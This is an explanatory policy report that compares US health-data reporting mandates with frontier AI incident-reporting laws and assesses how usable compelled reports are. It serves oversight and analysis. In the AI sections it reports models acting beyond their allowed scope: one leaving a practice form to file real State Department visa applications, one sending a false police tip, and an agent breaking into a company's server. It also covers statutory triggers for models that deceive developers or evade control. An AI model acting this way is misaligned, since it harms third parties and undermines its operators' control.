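# Compelled data reporting in US health IT as a model for frontier AI reporting

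## What is a data submission mandate, and how does US health care use them?

A data submission mandate is a legal duty to send specified data to a government body or its agent. US health care has long had such mandates. For example, laboratories must report measles cases to the health department, and hospitals that take Medicare payments must report how full their beds are. Legislators have begun to place similar duties on the companies that build the most advanced AI. Health care's experience can help show whether mandatory reporting gives regulators the information they need, since even when everyone complies, reports may be wrong or go unread.

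A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Statutes usually define the category by the computing power used to train the model, and sometimes by the developer's revenue or spending. An evaluation is a test, usually run by the model's developer, of what the model can do or how it behaves. An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system causes harm or escapes its operator's control, though each law, including California's SB 53, defines reportable incidents differently.

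### Sending data to the government, or letting it flow

Exchange mandates are closely related to submission mandates. They create a legal duty to let data flow to other parties, such as patients, clinicians or a shared network, but not necessarily to the government.

Under a submission mandate, the agency receives reports and can count the missing ones if it knows who was required to file. Under an exchange mandate, it receives no reports to check and learns of violations mostly through complaints. This is why the main federal exchange law requires officials to run a standard process for taking complaints from the public.

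For AI reporting, submission mandates are therefore useful as evidence of how good compelled data are, and exchange mandates as evidence of how software companies behave when the law requires them to release information they would rather keep. On the second question, a maker of health record software is probably a better stand-in for an AI developer than a hospital is.

Governments can also learn about problems without compelling anyone to report them. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, distinguishes three kinds of AI incident reporting: mandatory reporting, voluntary reporting by individuals and groups to an agency or professional body, and citizen reporting by the public, journalists and watchdogs. In health care, a single chain of reports can start as mandatory and become voluntary partway through.

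### The health duties

Notifiable disease laws work that way. State or local law requires clinicians or laboratories to report certain diseases, called notifiable diseases, to public health authorities. Health departments then choose whether to pass the data on to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. CDC's *How We Conduct Case Surveillance* calls the mandatory first step "case reporting" and the voluntary second step "case notification." CDC and the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists review a national list of notifiable diseases every year, but each state keeps its own list. Some states do not list coccidioidomycosis, a fungal infection, and according to CDC's *National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System (NNDSS)*, they send CDC no cases of it.

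The HITECH Act of 2009 paid for much of the infrastructure for health data reporting. Hospitals and clinics keep patient records in electronic health record (EHR) software, made by companies called EHR vendors. The Congressional Research Service's *The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act* estimates that only about 5% of physicians had a fully functional EHR when Congress passed the Act. From 2011 the Act offered extra payments to doctors and hospitals that used certified EHRs, and it later replaced the payments with penalties for those that did not. An EHR is certified when it has passed set functional tests and received federal approval. The payments came through Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme for people on low incomes.

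HITECH's hospital scheme is now the Medicare Promoting Interoperability Program. Under the *Calendar Year 2026 Medicare Promoting Interoperability Program Guide for Eligible Hospitals* (2026) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a hospital picks any continuous 180 days of the year, reports a set of measures and must score at least 80 points. An ordinary hospital that fails loses three quarters of the annual increase in its Medicare inpatient rates. Several requirements are statements the hospital makes about itself, such as that it has reviewed its security risks. Others concern data for public health agencies, so a federal payment rule now enforces a reporting duty that began in state law. Connecticut DPH's *Promoting Interoperability* lists these requirements as syndromic surveillance (early signals of illness, before a diagnosis), immunisation records, electronic case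 reports and reportable laboratory results.

A condition of participation is a stricter mandate, because a hospital must meet it to receive any payment from Medicare or Medicaid. CMS's *Updates to the Condition of Participation (CoP) Requirements for Hospitals* (2024) required hospitals to send CDC weekly figures on COVID-19, influenza and RSV (a common respiratory virus) from 1 November 2024, along with counts of staffed and occupied beds. These data do not pass through a state health department. Each week's data, Sunday to Saturday, were due the following Tuesday night, though psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals had to report only once a year. CMS planned to check submissions in 28-day blocks and to send a series of warning letters, with expulsion from both programmes as the last resort.

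The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 contains the main federal exchange mandate. It targets information blocking, which means a practice likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless the law requires the practice or an exception covers it. *Enforcement Alert* (2025), from the health department's inspector general (OIG) and its office for health technology (ONC), says the exceptions include steps to protect privacy or security. The U.S. Code's *Information blocking* section gives examples of blocking, such as setting up software in nonstandard ways that make exchange harder, or obstructing a customer who wants to export complete records and move to another system. A vendor or network is liable if it knows or should know that a practice is likely to interfere. A hospital or doctor is liable only if it also knows that the practice is unreasonable.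 Vendors and networks face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while providers face "disincentives" that the health department sets by rule.

Some states went further and made providers join a health information exchange (HIE), an organisation or network that moves patient records between providers. New York's rule, in its March 2024 text, covered hospitals with certified EHRs. A North Carolina General Assembly statute, *Required participation in HIE Network for some providers*, requires providers to submit clinical and demographic data twice a day as a condition of receiving state funds, but only for patients whose care the state pays for. Pharmacies submit claims once a day. Chiropractors, ambulance services, opticians and several other groups do not have to take part. A 2022 law suspended enforcement of the requirement until the legislature reformed it, according to *What Does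 the Law Mandate?* by NC HIEA, the authority that runs the network.

North Carolina's law is hard to classify. Its stated purposes include coordinating care between providers, which is a goal of data exchange, and letting the state evaluate its health spending, which requires the state to hold the data.

### One laboratory result, from the bench to CDC

Salmonellosis, a bacterial infection that usually comes from food, is often mild. If someone in North Carolina catches it and stays home, there is no test result to report, so the reporting chain fails before any legal duty arises.

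CDC's *Electronic Laboratory Reporting (ELR)* describes what happens after a doctor orders a test and the result is positive. The result enters the laboratory's information system, either directly from the instrument or when a technician types it in, and a typing error at this point can carry through to later steps. The software then builds a message in HL7 version 2.5.1, a standard format for health messages in which each item has a fixed place. It may also translate the laboratory's own name for the test into a code from LOINC, a shared catalogue of tests.

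Before going live, NC DPH, the state's Division of Public Health, asks laboratories to map their local codes to standard vocabularies, including the codes for details such as race and gender, and to test their messages. If a laboratory later adds a new test and nobody maps its code, the state's computer may not be able to identify the result. Messages travel through a secure public health messaging system or the state's HIE. Laboratories elsewhere may still use an older version of HL7 or type results into a web page. CDC's *Implementing ELR* lists both among the accepted methods.

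State disease laws require hospitals and clinicians, as well as laboratories, to report cases, and an EHR can generate a case report automatically when it contains a diagnosis on the list. West Virginia Bureau for Public Health's *Electronic Laboratory Report (ELR) Implementation Guide* requires results from both the hospital that ordered the test and the facility that reports it. Having two senders makes a missed case less likely, but it also makes it likely that the state will receive the same infection twice. North Carolina therefore has a deduplication step, which NC DPH's *Guidelines for Electronic Laboratory Reporting to the NC Division of Public Health* (2023) describes for laboratories. Errors in that step can cause one patient to be counted as two, or two patients to be counted as one.

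When a report arrives, the health department links it to an existing case or opens a new one. Depending on the disease, staff may interview the patient and trace contacts, and they add what they learn to the case record. The state then has the information it needs to act, and the law requires no further reporting.

The state then voluntarily notifies CDC. It removes the patient's identity and sends a new HL7 message that follows a "message mapping guide", CDC's list of the fields it wants for each disease. CDC's *MMG Implementation Frequently Asked Questions* shows several problems that can arise at this step. CDC's system rejects a message that lacks a mandatory field. It accepts a message with only the mandatory fields, but CDC considers those insufficient for national surveillance. The agency ranks the other fields by priority and encourages states to fill them in. CDC identifies a case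 by its local record number and reporting jurisdiction, so a state that changes either when sending a correction creates a second case in the federal database.

Formats differ by disease as well as by state. A health department may send some conditions in HL7 and others in an older format until it has adopted every guide. CDC's *Jurisdiction Implementation of NNDSS HL7® Case Notification Messages* (2026) still lists, for each disease, which states are piloting the new messages and which use them routinely. CDC recommends that states send data daily, and it publishes provisional counts each week and final counts each year. Those counts include the patient from North Carolina if every reporting step worked.

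### When is a report usable?

Information is usable if it is complete, accurate, timely and comparable enough to change a regulator's decision. Public health has precise tests for most of these qualities. *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems*, by German, Lee and colleagues, sets out the tests that CDC recommends, and little in them is specific to disease.

Completeness can mean the share of required fields that the sender filled in, which anyone holding the forms can count. It can also mean the share of events that should have been reported and were. Epidemiologists call this second measure sensitivity, and calculate it by dividing the number of real cases reported by the total number of real cases, including those nobody reported. A register might contain every case but have half the fields blank, or have fully completed forms for only a tenth of the cases.

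The regulator cannot determine C, the number of unreported cases, from the reports alone. Evaluators have to check an outside source, such as medical records, or estimate the total number of cases by capture-recapture, which compares two independent lists. Suppose hospital records show 80 cases, laboratory records show 60, and 40 people appear on both. The laboratory recorded 40 of the hospital's 80 cases, or half. If it also recorded half of all cases, the true total is about 120. The two lists together name only 100 people, so about 20 are on neither. The estimate fails if both lists miss the same kinds of cases. German and colleagues point out that a system with low sensitivity can still show a trend, as long as its sensitivity stays steady.

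Accuracy concerns whether the reports are true. For whole reports, the measure is the share of reported cases that are real, A/(A + B), called the "predictive value positive". When it is low, investigators waste time on false cases. Checking individual fields requires comparing the submitted values with the originals, which is called a validation audit when an outside party does it. Accuracy and completeness can conflict, because a system that detects more real cases may also pick up more false ones.

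Timeliness is the time between steps in a reporting system, and the acceptable delay depends on how the recipient will use the data. German and colleagues cite a system for *Shigella*, a cause of dysentery, in which officials learned of the typical case 11 days after symptoms began. By then the infection could have passed to a second person and then a third. The same delay would hardly matter to someone using the data to plan next year's budget.

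Data are comparable when different senders use the same terms to mean the same thing. Disease surveillance relies on standard case definitions, which specify the symptoms and laboratory results that make a case "confirmed" or "probable". A change in the definition or a better diagnostic test can raise the count even when the disease has not become more common. CSET similarly worries that a patchwork of state and sector rules would make AI incident data too inconsistent to combine.

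The last test is whether the data changed what anyone did. German and colleagues ask evaluators to list the actions that followed from a system's output. They give a modest example of success from Kentucky, where a surveillance scheme in 1983 solicited reports of hepatitis A instead of waiting for them, at a direct cost of about $4,300 in staff time and telephone bills. It found nine cases that the ordinary system would have missed. Those patients' contacts received preventive treatment, which averted an estimated seven further infections.

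## What must frontier AI developers report today, and to whom?

No US federal law clearly requires AI companies to report when their models break out of a test or hack into other computers, as *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) noted at the end of November. Some states require reports of AI incidents, within limits. California's SB 53 is already in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. The European Union has its own reporting requirement. At the US federal level, there is a White House demand with no stated penalty, a set of voluntary practices and two bills that have not become law.

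Some of these rules require developers to disclose evaluation results, either when they release a model or every few months. Others require them to report incidents. A regulator can tell when evaluation results are overdue, just as a health agency can tell when a hospital has missed its weekly bed count. But if no incident report arrives, the regulator can't tell from that alone whether the developer failed to report an incident or had none to report, just as a hospital that sends no measles report may have had no measles cases.

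### Who has to report

The text of New York's law, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. California uses the same revenue figure, according to Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*

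In both states, every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones must disclose risk assessments. New York's main penalty clause also applies only to large developers, so the state could not use it to fine a small frontier developer that broke the law by hiding an incident.

New York's law was quite different when the legislature first passed it. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought the state "neatly into alignment with California", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Illinois followed in mid-2026 with SB 315, which KPMG (2026) describes as based on the California and New York laws. According to Fischer and Presta, SB 315 has the same 72-hour deadline as New York's law and essentially the same definition of an incident. KPMG suggests that these similar laws could create a national standard in practice, without action by Congress. CSIS's *Toward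 a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

California's 2026 legislative session does not seem to have changed SB 53's reporting duty. The law firm WilmerHale's review, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), highlights two new laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, which create a framework for AI audits and for independent organisations that verify AI systems. Two months after the governor's deadline for signing bills, Fischer and Presta gave SB 53's reporting deadlines as 15 days and 24 hours, the same as in the original law.

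### What is a critical safety incident?

A developer has to report only a "critical safety incident". Fischer and Presta call the definitions in the three states essentially the same. New York State Senate's text lists four types:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to them or theft of them, "that results in death or bodily injury" (weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them has the model);
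- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or ..." that the developer has put in place.

The first three require harm to have occurred. The second probably requires enormous harm, because the law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or evaded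 the control of its developer or user.

Deception is the only trigger that does not require harm. The model must have deceived its developer, not only a third party, and must have done so outside a test designed to provoke deception and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Suppose an agent leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's server. If it injures nobody, does less than $1 billion of damage and does not try to hide its actions from its developer, it probably meets none of the four triggers. California officials said that OpenAI's July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, fell below the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

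U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill that copies this list but drops the harm requirement from two of the four types of incident. The first type becomes "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" and the third becomes "loss of control of such model", with no mention of death or injury in either. The other two are almost unchanged, so the bill would require harm for only one type, compared with three under state law.

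If a foreign government stole a model's weights, New York's definition would not cover the theft until someone got hurt, whereas the bill would require the developer to report it within 72 hours. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so someone would have to decide whether the term covers an agent that operates outside its permitted folder for a minute before a monitor stops it.

### What goes into an incident report

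SB 53's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires frontier AI developers to send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services. Each report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York requires the same four items.

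This is very little compared with the fields CDC wants for each disease. The AI laws have no separate field for the incident's cause, the number of people affected or the developer's response. A developer that learns more later "may" amend its report, but does not have to. New York's office can issue regulations requiring more information after an incident, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department add items too.

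California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Fischer and Presta describe the 24-hour rule as covering any accident that poses such a risk, but the statute applies it only to critical safety incidents.

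New York's deadline is 72 hours, measured from a different starting point. Under the codified text, New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to have "a reasonable belief" that one has. A company therefore cannot delay the deadline by leaving its internal investigation open.

None of these deadlines starts when the incident occurs. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Even if a 72-hour rule had applied, the first two months of delay would have been lawful. A short deadline makes reports prompt only if developers detect incidents quickly.

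Both states exempt the reports from their public records laws, a choice some people dispute. The public will see anonymised and aggregated information once a year, in California from 2027 and in New York from 2028. Members of the public can also report incidents. The agencies must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
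|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Bill, not law |
| Who must report incidents | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident; three of four types require harm | Essentially the same as California | Critical safety incident; one of four types requires harm |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent risk |
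| Required content | Date, why the event qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | The same four items | Date, why the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and anything that regulations add |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risk, a suitable authority | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent risk, a suitable authority | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; for imminent risk, law enforcement |
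| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Exempt from public records law; anonymised annual summary from 2028 | Only staff with a specific need to know have access; anonymised annual summary from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one (large developers) | $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation |
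| Source | Counsel Stack; Merken and Scarcella | New York State Senate | U.S. House of Representatives |

New York also requires large developers to register. They must file a statement naming their owners and contact people, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it operates in the state without one, and it publishes a list of filers. The state will therefore know which large developers must report, but the register can't show which incidents they have failed to report.

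New York's system for administering and enforcing the RAISE Act is new. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first full-time appointment in September. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), by mid-November the office had opened registration, with a deadline of 1 January, and the state's attorney general had announced a unit to enforce the law.

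### What must developers disclose about evaluations?

The New York State Senate's text requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website when it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an old one. Smaller developers need only give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company can include all this in a system card, the document that AI companies commonly publish with a new model. Merken and Scarcella describe a similar duty in California to publish risk assessments.

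The law requires each large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it sets risk thresholds, checks whether a model crosses them, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with a justification, within 30 days. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. But the law does not say which tests to run, so two developers could both follow their frameworks and still publish results that nobody can compare, because they chose different tests and thresholds.

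Ziosi (2026) points out in *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting SB 53 into practice, that AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise and that AI changes so quickly that rules written too early can entrench bad policy. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the claims. But officials may not be able to check them, since neither state requires developers to submit the raw results.

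Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. In New York they must explain each redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years, but they do not have to send it to the state. The FRONTIER Act would require them to send it to the Commerce Department.

A model used only inside the company needs no transparency report, because a model counts as deployed only when it is made available to outsiders. Giving outsiders access mainly to help develop or evaluate the model does not count. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers must send New York's office a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. California also has a confidential channel for such summaries. These are true submission mandates, since the state receives a document on a known date, but the developer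 decides how to make the assessment and what the summary says.

Developers may not make a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk in either kind of disclosure, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

The FRONTIER Act would add outside checks based on a developer's revenue and AI spending. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need an annual audit of whether it follows its framework. A very large one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". This organisation would judge at least every six months whether the framework and the company's safety measures are good enough, and would send its findings to the government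 and the company at the same time. It would have a right to see unredacted records.

### The European duty

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track "serious incidents" and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice adds more specific deadlines.

The EU definition of a serious incident also centers on harm. According to Fischer and Presta, it covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The European Commission has said in non-binding guidance that cybersecurity breaches also count. The definition is somewhat broader than California's because property damage does not have to reach $1 billion, but it is unclear whether it covers an AI agent that breaks into a computer and does little damage.

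### What has the federal government asked for?

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Hoefer explains that Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications.

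The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded within days by telling companies that they must disclose and remedy incidents. It called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. Its statement gave no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), which relayed a report by Axios.

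The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. It put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of designing a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (where a user gets round a model's safeguards). Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The task force has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle its approach. A company that wants good relations with the White House has a strong reason to report, but the demand is not a submission mandate, because no identified law backs it.

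The same is true of the safety accord that six AI companies signed with the White House in September. In December, the companies agreed to dates for hiring outside auditors, forming internal safety teams and setting minimum standards for technical controls. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary. None of the dated commitments involves reporting incidents to the government.

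The most detailed federal document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), is also voluntary. It comes from the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). One of its ten practices is to notify the government. The document introduces the term "control incident" for an event in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed to limit the task or keep humans in charge. Such an incident can happen in development, evaluation or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company.

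"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to do it. If a hacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the result is not mainly a control incident, however bad it is. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

The visa applications show how much this definition differs from the states'. Hoefer thinks they look very much like a control incident, since the model left its practice environment without instructions. But they injured nobody and caused no damage on the scale of $1 billion, so they were not a critical safety incident under state law unless the model also deceived Anthropic about them. The federal definition covers failures of control even before they do damage, but it leaves out a terrorist's use of a model to build a weapon, which state law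 covers only after harm has occurred.

The word "significant" leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. Under the guidance, organisations are meant to set their own criteria and severity scores, with a common scale left for future work. Without a shared definition, a company with strict criteria will appear to have more incidents than a careless one.

Some older laws written for other risks do apply to AI companies. Under Securities and Exchange Commission rules, a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require notice of certain breaches of personal data. But as Merken and Scarcella point out, a company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data leaked and investors lost nothing.

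### The two bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The sponsors present the bill as a single national standard to replace a patchwork of state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). This makes it part of a wider dispute over preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Under the bill, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports and could then sue developers that broke the rules.

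The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, is narrower in scope but has a broader trigger. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) says that developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about models that attempt, successfully or not, to evade human oversight, bypass safeguards or undermine their operator's control. They would also have to report unauthorised access to model weights and incidents involving potential chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber threats. In the most serious cases, the department would have to inform Congress within 48 hours. Moran reportedly believes that a separate reporting bill has a better chance of passing than a larger package. Neither bill had become law by 30 November, when Fischer and Presta described the gap in federal law.

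State law could make even voluntary federal standards binding on developers that opt in, without action by Congress. California and New York each allow their agency to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's own incident rules, if its reporting standards are at least roughly as strict and it aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and it violates state law if it fails to do so. New York would still receive a copy of every report the developer sent to federal authorities. California's law does not require copies, so the state could receive fewer reports than under its own rules.

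## What makes organisations submit the data they owe?

US governments have tried paying organisations to share health data, threatening to cut their funding, and passing a law with no penalty. The evidence is strongest for payment, partly because Congress excluded some hospitals from the offer, which created a comparison group.

### Paying hospitals to adopt electronic records

The only hospitals eligible for HITECH's bonus payments were those providing short-term acute care. Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017, *Health Affairs*) compared how fast EHR adoption rose in eligible and ineligible hospitals before the payments (2008–10) and after they began (2011–15). The sample had 4,268 eligible hospitals and 851 ineligible ones, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*. The data came from the annual hospital survey of the American Hospital Association (2017).

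Among eligible hospitals, adoption rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, the annual rise went from 0.1 to 3.3 points, as the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) reports. Subtracting one group's change from the other's gives a rough estimate of what HITECH added:

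(14.2 − 3.2) − (3.3 − 0.1) = 7.8 percentage points a year

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that sped up adoption equally in both groups, such as cheaper software. It assumes that without HITECH both groups would have sped up by the same number of points. That may be wrong, because eligible hospitals were already adopting EHRs much faster in 2008–10 and their adoption may have been about to speed up more anyway. The estimate could also be too low if vendors improved their products because of HITECH money, since ineligible hospitals would have benefited too and the comparison misses that part of the effect.

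The study can't separate the effect of the payments from the effect of the threatened cuts. HITECH's payment cuts for those who did not take part began in 2015, according to *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program*, and hospitals knew for years that the cuts were coming. The study also measured whether hospitals had the software, not whether they sent anyone good data.

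Health Data Management puts HITECH's incentives for acute care hospitals at $21 billion, or about $5 million for each eligible hospital in the sample. In return, adoption of electronic health records passed 90% within a decade, though small, rural and independent hospitals moved more slowly, according to *The digital divide in adoption and advanced use of electronic health records*. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services* reports that about 98% of hospitals took part, compared with 60% of eligible office-based providers. It also relays a complaint that HITECH became a "check the box" programme. HITECH rewarded processes, such as adopting secure email and counting the messages, and did little to spread more advanced functions.

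Payment helps organisations that would comply if they could afford to. A hospital without an EHR had to buy one before it could send electronic data. A frontier developer already has its test results and incident logs, so a subsidy would probably change its behaviour much less.

### North Carolina threatened to withhold money

North Carolina tried threatening to withhold funding. A 2015 law required providers to connect to HealthConnex, the state's health information exchange, as a condition of receiving state health funds. Losing those funds could threaten the survival of a practice with many Medicaid patients.

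Hospitals and clinicians with an EHR had to start connecting to North Carolina's health information exchange by 1 June 2018, according to NC Medicaid's *Message from Dave Richard, Deputy Secretary for Medical Assistance* (2018). But *HIE Extension Process Change*, a notice on NCTracks, the state's Medicaid billing site, says that any organisation that missed the date got an automatic extension once it had a signed agreement on file, and that its Medicaid payments continued. The legislature then moved the deadline for dentists and surgical centres to 2021, as NCTracks' *Are you in Compliance with NC Law* explains. It added a hardship exemption in 2019, moved another group of providers from June 2020 to October 2021, and later gave all remaining providers until 1 January 2023. Six months before that deadline, it suspended the rule that made connecting a condition of funding.

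By March 2022 the state had not withheld money from any provider. The NC HIEA Advisory Board's *Recommendations to Support Enforcement of the Statewide Health Information Exchange Act* (2022) gives several reasons besides the extensions. The law named no agency to enforce it, provided no money for enforcement and set up no appeals process. The state also had no list of who had to connect. Medicaid had records of the clinicians it paid, and the HIE had records of the organisations that had signed agreements, but nobody could reliably match the two.

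The board also had a more basic objection, that such a severe penalty could hurt the people the law was meant to help. Providers who lost state funds, or feared losing them, might stop treating state-funded patients, who would then find it harder to get care.

Whether the threat worked depends heavily on which organisations one counts. In late 2021 the HIE authority spent four months building a list by hand.

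| Date | Who is counted | Connected | Signed, still connecting | Not engaged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 85,865 clinicians and organisations | 68% | 10% | 22% | NC HIEA Advisory Board |
| November 2021 | 18,197 organisations only | 35% | 14% | 51% | NC HIEA Advisory Board |
| November 2022 | 23,550 organisations only | 40% | 27% | 32% | NC HIEA Advisory Board |

The 68% is high because a large health system brings in all its clinicians when it connects, while a dental practice brings in one or two. Part of the rise from 35% to 40% came from a change in which organisations were counted. The NC HIEA Advisory Board's *Response to NC Session Law 2022-74* (2023) notes in a footnote that the number of organisations grew because the authority added some from its own onboarding system. Those organisations had already signed or connected, so adding them raised the rate.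 The number of organisations that had not engaged at all is less affected by such additions, and it fell from 9,238 to 7,604. That is real progress, but the deadline may not be the only cause, because the authority had also sent about 28,000 letters and emails in early 2022.

A later count uses a different list of organisations, so it can't extend the trend. In March 2026, about 30% of the organisations in the state's Medicaid file were sending data, based on the rural and urban figures in NC HIEA's *Advisory Board Meeting* (2026). Among primary care practices in the most advanced tier of Medicaid's care management scheme, the rate was 78%. Connected practices in that tier had about 2,070 Medicaid patients on average, compared with about 1,170 for unconnected ones.

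Coverage is much higher when measured by patients than by organisations. By early 2022, 82% of Medicaid patients and 95% of those in the State Health Plan, which covers state employees and teachers, had records in HealthConnex. A regulator can get data on most patients by connecting the big providers, but that won't reveal a rare event at a small clinic.

The differences between groups suggest that the legal threat was not the main reason providers connected. All 140 hospitals had connected by November 2021. Of the providers that served only Medicaid patients, 75% had connected, compared with 34% of those that served only State Health Plan patients, even though both groups stood to lose state funds. The board thinks federal money partly explains the gap, because it led the authority to connect Medicaid providers first. Among behavioural health providers, 40% had connected. They had mostly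 missed out on HITECH's incentives years earlier, and many still had no EHR.

Cost and capacity mattered too. In a 2020 state survey of Medicaid primary care providers, 43% of those not yet connected said they needed training and 22% said they needed more staff. Of 21 EHR vendors that answered another survey, two thirds charged for the connection, and about half of those charged $5,000 or more. Providers that had signed up also faced a queue, which the board expected in early 2023 to take another four to five years to clear.

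The board asked the legislature to replace the funding condition with an annual fee for organisations that choose not to connect, and to exempt those making an honest effort. This would be a smaller penalty that officials might actually use. A 2025 bill proposed such a fee along with civil penalties, but BillTrack50 (2025) shows no movement after the bill went to committee that April. The June 2026 slides for NC HIEA's *Advisory Board Meeting* (2026) still list a "revised compliance framework" among the authority's requests to the legislature.

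### California started with no penalty

California's Data Exchange Framework is a set of common rules with a single data sharing agreement. A 2021 law required most hospitals, medical groups, nursing facilities, health insurers and laboratories to sign the agreement by 31 January 2023. The law "did not establish enforcement or accountability mechanisms", according to *Data Exchange Framework (DxF) Stakeholder Advisory Committee Meeting #1* (2026) from HCAI, the state department that now runs the scheme.

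More than 1,400 organisations had nonetheless signed by February 2023, just after the deadline, according to *over 1400 health care organizations joined the data exchange* (2023) from CDII, the state office then in charge. By April 2025 the California Health Care Foundation (2025) counted nearly 4,500. It also warned that the state had no way to ensure that they participated meaningfully, and cited Michigan, Maryland and New York as states whose governing boards have clear legal authority. California offered grants to organisations that signed, so the law was not their only incentive.

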